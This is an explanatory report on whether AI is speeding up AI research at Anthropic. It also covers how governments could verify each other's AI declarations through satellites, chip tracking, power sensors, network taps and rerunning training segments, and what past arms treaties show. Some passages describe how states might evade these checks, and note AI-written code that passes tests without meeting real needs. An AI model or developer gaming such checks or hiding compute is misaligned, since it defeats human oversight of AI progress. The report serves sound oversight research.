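The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from training models to reason, as OpenAI's did a year earlier, rather than from the help of AI agents. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly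 doubled.

The industry's best score can hide this kind of catching up, since it reflects only whichever company is ahead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company needing to speed up.

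METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That doesn't rule out reasoning training, since a company can move compute to it from other kinds of training without using more in total. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it could probably check whether this happened, but its readers can't.

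By October 2026, METR thought that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though this was a subjective and very uncertain guess. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

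The interviews show why it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's own staff had not reached a consensus on AI's share.

### What readers can conclude without the redacted evidence

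Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive.

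Readers can still reasonably conclude that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have been rising faster, probably by a substantial amount, because they have a published range of estimates and a named method. They have only METR's judgment for the 80% figure and for its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the bottleneck finding one of the most important results. A bottleneck would keep a twofold speedup from becoming a tenfold one, so outsiders would very much want to see the analysis behind that finding.

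There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming a prior belief. METR also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

There are other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Anthropic had also invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). Investors might welcome evidence of fast progress even if regulators would not.

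### What a doubling implies about researchers

If progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so she assumes that labor $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally:

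$$R = L^{0.5}K^{0.5}$$

With $K$ unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery $R$ takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, a fixed amount of AI help would speed up progress at first, but the effect would gradually fade. To keep progress at twice the old rate for months, AI's help has to keep growing, and Cotra guesses that today's figure is about tenfold.

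The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Tripling the rate of discovery would take less than five times the labor if labor's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39 times if it were 0.3. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and since Cotra's estimate is also weak, the agreement adds little support to either figure.

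METR's staff disagree about how to interpret this kind of data. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. In a simple model where research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code gives twice as much research ($8^{1/3} = 2$). But Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR reject his conclusion.

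### Why people misjudge their own speedup

In a trial METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. Waiting for an answer and correcting it may feel easier than writing code, even when it takes more time.

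AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is weak evidence about today's models. The gap between what people felt and what happened is more relevant. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, it reported in its February update (METR, 2026) that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI halves the time for three of them and saves six minutes on each of the others, so it saves 22% of the total time. If the developer keeps the first three out of the experiment, METR measures a saving of 10%. METR therefore considered its new estimate a likely lower bound. The experiment was also missing the most enthusiastic users of AI, who are probably most like the staff of an AI company.

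Surveys tend to err in the other direction. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours might truthfully report a thirtyfold speedup, even though they would never have made the chart without AI. Partly for this reason, METR asked about speed and value separately in its May survey. AI can also make valuable work possible that a question about speed doesn't capture.

Even an accurate estimate for one person doesn't apply to the whole company, because experiments still have to wait for compute and may fail.

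### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answers and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

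METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal research tests and monitoring that readers could not see. METR recommended better surveys and more evidence that would give an earlier warning.

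The August risk report was harder to assess because the models were much better. Its public version put the speedup from AI below twofold. In November, METR still thought the risk was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The available measures are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the company a lot of discretion.

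Whether a company has reached a threshold for AI-driven progress can depend on the baseline. Cotra explains that Anthropic's July policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. But METR warned that its own comparison period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace earlier, progress could be double METR's baseline rate and still fall short of the threshold.

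### Tests are running out of difficulty

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, has a similar problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, that point lies beyond the longest tasks in the test, and the estimate becomes a guess.

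This had already happened by early 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. By April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

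METR responded on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

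Making tests hard enough for future models will take a lot of expert time. If METR wrote 50 tasks that each took 100 hours and had two experts try every one, the experts would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. At the current pace, models could complete half of such tasks about seven months from now.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a person. Such errors could plausibly make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had used more highly skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler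 could not check without more data.

Both the horizon and Anthropic's index are strongest for work that a computer can grade, and companies train their models heavily on such work. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in AI progress on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Work that passes a test may also fall short of what a project needs. METR reported in one of its *Notes* from March that people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

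The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgment matters more for full self-improvement than another gain in coding, because AI that can't tell a good research project from a bad one still needs people. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

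### What would settle the disagreement with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's report of steady progress and METR's findings could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google DeepMind, or it may have been catching up. The two companies also use different indexes. If AI had made Google DeepMind's progress 1.2 times as fast, the change could easily be too small to detect with a measure as uncertain as METR's. Google DeepMind's progress might even have slowed without AI, as ideas got harder to find.

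OpenAI's results are also inconclusive. Its models' perplexity has improved sharply since February 2026. Reasoning training can't have caused this, because perplexity doesn't capture its effects, but a larger training run could have, rather than help from AI.

Another dispute concerns how far benchmark gains carry over to daily research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and the company's own version of the capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that agents inside the companies can reliably do only much shorter tasks than forecasts assume. He uses benchmark scores to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times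 Google's (about 9 minutes).

Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR measured horizons of at most 27 hours for public models at 50% reliability, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter. Some of the tasks that staff gave the agents may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Even if the true gap is a tenth as large, AI is much less useful in real research than one would expect from its test scores. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the same data, which would show whether its agents do better.

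Data from several companies would be more informative than more data from one. At Anthropic, reasoning training, hiring and the use of agents all grew at around the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Other companies made these changes at different times, so each explanation predicts a different pattern across companies.

| Explanation | What the companies' records should show |
|---|---|
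| AI is speeding up research | Progress accelerates after each company starts relying on agents, and again as the agents improve |
| Anthropic was late to reasoning training | Each company speeds up once, soon after it expands that training |
| Hiring made the difference | Progress follows the number of researchers, even where they use few agents |
| Companies are training for the tests | Scores rise faster on familiar benchmarks than on new, private ones |

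To check these predictions, an outside group would need to run the same unpublished tests on every company's models, including unreleased ones and older ones back to about 2023. It would also need the date each model went into wide internal use, each company's figures on compute efficiency, and quarterly figures for headcount, agent use and each kind of training compute.

Companies could also run an experiment for a few months, randomly assigning some research projects the newest model and others the previous one, then comparing the results without telling the graders which model was used. Nobody would have to work without AI, so researchers would have less reason to hold tasks back, as developers in METR's study did. The experiment would show how much the latest improvement in AI helped the next round of research. Self-improvement depends on that link. METR's explanation would look much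 weaker if each new model helped no more than the last, or if Google DeepMind's agents caught up with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's progress still didn't accelerate.

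## Can one government check what another declares?

A government could require its own companies to run an experiment like that, but it can't require another country's companies to do so, and it may not believe the results they report. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Until they do, neither can tell whether the other is keeping the agreement.

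An inspector can only check a claim that is specific enough to be proved false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for governing AI into such claims. The country being inspected also has to find the check acceptable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a country its rival is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agreement may be politically possible only if the states involved can check compliance.

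In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm two things: that declared uses of AI chips are described accurately, and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but a government could probably defeat the first three until engineers make substantial progress.

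### Where the data centers are

Large data centers are the easiest thing to check because they are visible from space. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power Huawei has at its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, without any declaration from China.

They started with the cooling equipment, since a computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. Satellite images showed far fewer cooling towers in the North zone, so those buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

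The images also showed which buildings were running. Moving fans leave colored smears in some satellite photographs, and water vapor can form above a working cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the first building in operation by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August, and forecasts that the fourth will open in December. The three running buildings use about 170 MW, assuming that about 76% of their racks are full, which is the rate reported for the area.

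To convert megawatts to chips, Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76% as much work as an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

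The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. A Chinese declaration of 50,000 or 120,000 would be consistent with this evidence, but one of 10,000 would look false. The estimate also relies on facts that people in China chose to make public, such as the chip's performance and the occupancy rate, and it would get worse if they published less.

American companies' claims can fail the same test. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported in January that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at a site that was supposed to have reached 1 GW.

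Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier it cites detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A 10 MW site fits in a 2,000-square-meter building but needs cooling towers, which only about 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

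Electricity records could help, but inspectors would need to get them from the utilities, and a steady 10 MW load might also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW figure rests on a single public analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. If a government is trying to hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not fully rule out ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

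Satellites are a reasonable way to police the very largest training runs but a poor way to police a strict halt. If each H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. They would reach 10²⁴, the limit on training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about three days. Satellites will also become less useful as better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

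### How many chips there are

Inspectors could also track new chips from production to installation, because so few companies supply the key parts and equipment. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using mostly public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner. The AI Futures Project's plan assumes that the US and China could together trace 98.5% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that after more work, something like a million chips would still be unaccounted for worldwide, about nine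 times as many as Horinger is probably running.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate how chips are distributed among countries. The production data matter for China because customs records can miss Huawei's chips, which don't have to cross a border to reach Horinger.

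Once a government has declared a site, inspectors can go inside and count the chips, much as they check nuclear facilities. Counting needs no new technology, but a count in March doesn't prove that the same chips were there in June. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors combine their visits with remote surveillance and satellite images. For AI chips, tamper-proof cameras and a register of each chip's location could cover the time between visits. Inspectors would learn how large each site is, which a government may consider sensitive, but they wouldn't need to see any code or models.

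### Whether the chips are training or serving a model

Training a model and answering users' requests draw electricity in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Software learned the patterns of permitted work (answering requests or sitting idle) and flagged anything different. Without any examples of training to learn from, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the chip was training a model. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

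These are good results, but they come from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. If 100,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything. The method also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording. They could test the system regularly by running some training themselves and checking that it raised an alarm.

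Power readings can also show whether a declaration leaves anything out. A site with 100,000 chips can do 72 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. Suppose the sensors show that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared training, experiments and customer service add up to only 69 million. Inspectors would want an explanation for the missing 3 million chip-hours, which equal more than 4,000 chips working all month. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Here it would work only if the sensors were accurate to within about 4%. Converting power readings into an amount of AI work is also still an unsolved technical problem.

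Network monitoring could add detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would fingerprint all the data passing through and send the inspector only the fingerprints. Later, the inspector could pick some fingerprints and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without revealing it to the inspector.

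Their design does not require either the US or China to trust a processor that the other controls, because the two would find it very hard to agree that any one processor had no hidden flaws. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, which lets the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Equipping a whole data center would be a much larger job, and inspectors would still have to watch the building to make sure it had no other connections.

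The device covers only what enters and leaves. AI systems that improve their successors could do much of that work inside, so inspectors would probably also want taps between the chips. Security features in the chips would give inspectors the clearest view. But Baker and colleagues warn that those features have severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and that companies might have to replace insecure chips.

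Even a perfect method for telling training from serving would miss much of what matters for self-improvement. An AI agent designing experiments and a chatbot helping a customer are both already trained models generating text, so their power readings can look much the same.

### What a training run produced

A developer can prove later that it hasn't rewritten its training records, without showing them to anyone now. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. If a single digit in the file changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the file. Yonadav Shavit proposed using commitments to check rules on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). With some additions from later papers, the procedure would go like this:

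1. The developer lodges a fingerprint of its training method before it starts. *Training Witnesses* (2026) includes this step, which stops a developer from choosing a more convenient description afterward.
2. It divides the run into segments, each covering a fixed number of updates to the model. For every segment, it saves the model's state at the start, the training data in the order used, and the state at the end.
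3. It computes a fingerprint of each segment's record, and then combines these into a single fingerprint, which it gives to the inspector.
4. Now the inspector draws segments at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), the random numbers come from a source that doesn't exist until after the commitment, so the developer can't predict which segments it will have to show. The order is essential. As *OVIG* (2026) explains, a developer that had already lodged its fingerprint can't change a record after learning that someone will check it.
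5. The developer hands over the records for those segments, and the inspector confirms that they match the fingerprint.
6. The inspector loads the starting state, repeats that piece of training, and compares the result with the end state in the record.

The two results will rarely match exactly, because computers may do the same arithmetic in a different order and round it differently. Inspectors therefore compare the mismatch with how far the model moved during the segment:

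$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{rerun}} - W_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

Here $W_{\text{start}}$ and $W_{\text{end}}$ are the recorded weights, and $W_{\text{rerun}}$ is the final weights from the inspector's rerun. If training moved the weights by 100 units and the rerun finished 1 unit away from $W_{\text{end}}$, the error is 1%. The inspector accepts errors below a limit that both sides set in advance.

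A fairly small number of reruns can catch widespread falsification. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of finding at least one, the same odds as for an evaluator reading transcripts at random. The total number of segments hardly affects this chance. If only 0.1% of the records are false, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector needs 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of finding one.

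The share of training that inspectors must repeat depends on the length of the segments. In a run with 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training. If the developer cuts the same run into 100,000 shorter segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3%. Shavit expected developers to accept 1% overhead much more easily than 20%. But shorter segments take more storage. If each saved state takes up a terabyte, 100,000 of them would fill 100 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing segments at intervals during training, so the developer can delete the rest as it goes. Because inspectors can rerun only a few segments, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that take less computation and that inspectors can apply to every segment.

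Repeating even one segment requires the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. The usual answer is to rerun the segment in a data center that both sides trust and let only the verdict leave. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think partial reruns there could verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's design and its data. Inspectors could also test the finished model there on agreed benchmarks, so a government could confirm another country's test scores without getting the model.

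This moves the trust problem into one small building, which two governments can guard together more easily than every data center in both countries. But Baker and colleagues list building these small trusted clusters as one of the unsolved challenges.

Repeating a declared training run can't rule out an undeclared one. To rule that out, inspectors need compute accounting or evidence from the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest having individual chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. In 2025 they expected the method to take one to five years to develop.

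Two companies are building or testing some of these ideas in hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have a commercial interest in verification, so the published failures will be especially useful. Success on one rack would also leave the method untested at the scale of a site like Horinger, which has more than 100,000 chips.

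### How much of the research AI did

This is the figure that matters most for self-improvement, and the hardest to check. No sensor can detect who thought of an experiment.

A foreign inspector could still test part of a claim like Anthropic's that AI leads 26% of its research. The company could regularly file fingerprints of its work records. The inspector would later pick tasks at random, and a model that both sides accepted would grade them inside the trusted data center. With 1,000 tasks and a true share of 26%, the sampling error would be about 2.7 percentage points either way. Differences between graders could add much more error, but inspectors would probably notice a jump to 70%.

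An inspector may be able to detect a false training record by repeating the calculations and getting a different result. But if a record claims that a person designed an experiment, the inspector has no calculation to repeat that would show whether an AI system suggested it first. The fingerprint shows only that the company hasn't changed the record since submitting it. Even an honest company's records would miss conversations and ideas that nobody wrote down.

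Inspectors would therefore have to talk to people. They could ask researchers separately what they did the previous week and what work they left to AI, then compare the answers with one another and with the computer logs. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple, and both have precedents. But nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a deception, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. An almost fully automated laboratory might have very few people to interview.

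Employees would also need legal permission to speak, because telling a foreign inspector about a frontier model could look like espionage in either country. An agreement could let them answer a narrow set of questions through a private channel. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own government. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without revealing how they got it.

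It may be better to write rules about something inspectors can measure. Kokotajlo suggested reserving 80% of a company's compute for customers and leaving 20% for research. Power sensors and network taps could provide evidence of how much compute served outside customers, and inspectors could check a sample of that traffic. They would not have to decide who deserved credit for an idea. But the rule would be cruder, because AI that gets better at research can do more with the same 20%.

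### What still rests on trust

Governments can check a data center's size without seeing anything very secret, but size is weak evidence of how close AI is to improving itself. Checking more revealing facts requires either a secure place to examine secrets or some trust in what people report.

| Declared fact | Main checks | Readiness | What the inspector sees | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
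| Location and power | Satellite images; utility records | Usable now above about 10 MW | Buildings and electricity use | That there are no smaller or hidden sites |
| Number of chips | Sales records; inspections | Usable now | Size and contents of each site | Where the untraced chips are |
| Training or serving | Power sensors; network taps | One-chip experiment; designs and early pilots | Electrical patterns and fingerprints | That monitoring covers every chip and cable |
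| Result of a training run | Rerunning random segments | Early pilots | A verdict from the trusted data center | The security of that data center |
| AI's share of research | Graded samples; interviews; whistleblowers | Interviews usable now; graded samples still an idea | Staff accounts; grades for sampled tasks | That records are honest and complete |

Developers could start publishing fingerprints of their training records before any agreement exists. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a training run, so a company could publish one today and let an inspector check the records years later. If nobody lodges a fingerprint of a 2027 training run in 2027, an inspector in 2029 will have no good way to tell the original records from ones the company rewrote. The company would also have to keep the records in the meantime, and a government hoping to negotiate an agreement could reasonably require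 this now.

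## What earlier arms treaties show about disclosure before agreement

A company that publishes fingerprints of its training records now would be preparing for a treaty that may never exist. Governments have disclosed facts before negotiating arms treaties, while concluding them, and after joining them. The results varied widely, partly because the other side could not always check the disclosures.

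| Case | When states disclosed facts | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1958–63 | Before formal negotiations | Scientists on each side, with very little data |
| First strategic arms agreement (SALT I), 1972 | Very little at any stage | Each side, from its own intelligence |
| Second strategic arms treaty (SALT II), 1979 | At signing | Each side, from its own intelligence |
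| Missile ban (INF), 1987 | Just before signing | Inspectors at declared sites |
| North Korea's nuclear declaration, 1992 | After joining the treaty | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1987 | Years after the treaty took effect | Nobody |

### The 1958 talks on detecting nuclear tests

In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that Western and Soviet scientists study how to detect secret nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev first refused, arguing that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

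The Conference of Experts met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer. Tests in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect because they produce sound waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, which are much like those from an earthquake. The experts planned to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, while an earthquake makes the ground drop first at some stations.

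American scientists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of underground events equivalent to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) or more. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on 160 to 170 land stations, with the less ambitious target of identifying events of five kilotons or more.

The Soviets made some concessions in the talks. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later declassified, Scoville describes how the Soviets tried to make detection look easy while the West stressed the difficulties. But after three Western scientists analyzed data overnight from more than 200 observations of nuclear tests, the Soviets accepted their less optimistic figures for detecting sound waves. The Soviets also agreed to flights over their territory to collect debris, with foreign observers on board.

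The weakness in the experts' report was its data on underground tests, which came from a single American explosion in 1957. The US carried out more tests in October 1958, just before negotiations on a treaty began, and found that the signals were only about 60% as strong as expected. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, American seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about five-kiloton events applied more closely to 20-kiloton events. American officials knew that the Soviets regarded the report as definitive, but decided to reopen it. The Soviets refused to consider the new data, objecting that the Americans had used the wrong instruments.

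Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Later experiments supported the theory, although the reduction was smaller. Cheating this way was also difficult and expensive. The US planned to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for a small test, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build it. People designing checks on AI should likewise estimate how much each way of cheating would cost, as well as whether it is possible.

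The two sides also came close to agreeing on a limit that neither understood. In 1960 both were willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. American experts were apparently using this relation between magnitude $m$ and explosive yield $Y$ in kilotons:

$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

By this formula, 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Richards and Zavales report that 4.75 was later found to correspond to about 10 kilotons at the American test site in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock transmitted the waves differently. The same limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviets. A treaty that capped AI models' scores on a test could have a similar flaw if the same score meant much more research automation in one country than in the other.

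### What the 1963 treaty kept

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but allowed them underground. The experts' findings help explain why underground tests were exempt. In December 1958, after the new data came in, American officials listed an atmosphere-only ban as a fallback. Eisenhower proposed a similar ban in 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban four years later, after the Cuban missile crisis and growing alarm about fallout.

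But the treaty didn't follow the science closely. It included none of the stations or inspections the experts had recommended, so each country had to monitor the others with its own equipment. It also banned tests in space, which an American panel had said in 1962 would be difficult to detect. To verify a ban on underground tests, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Even if they had agreed on a number, the Senate might well have rejected a treaty that included this ban.

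The doubts about monitoring underground tests proved far too pessimistic. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, researchers knew the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the US wanted in 1963, helped by a research program that began after the disappointing data of 1958. The US government raised its support for basic seismology from about $0.7 million a year to roughly the $18 million that a review panel recommended. If that research had started five years earlier, negotiators might have had good enough evidence for a complete ban. Instead, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

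### Agreeing without agreed numbers

In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union limited their missile submarines without agreeing on how many the Soviets had. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Henry Kissinger arguing about the number in Moscow the day before the two countries signed SALT I. The Soviets wanted to start from 48 modern submarines, while American intelligence estimated 41 to 43. Kissinger suggested leaving the current number out. "If you like to say you have 48, that's your privilege," he told them, as long as each additional submarine replaced older missiles, up to a ceiling of 62 submarines and 950 missiles.

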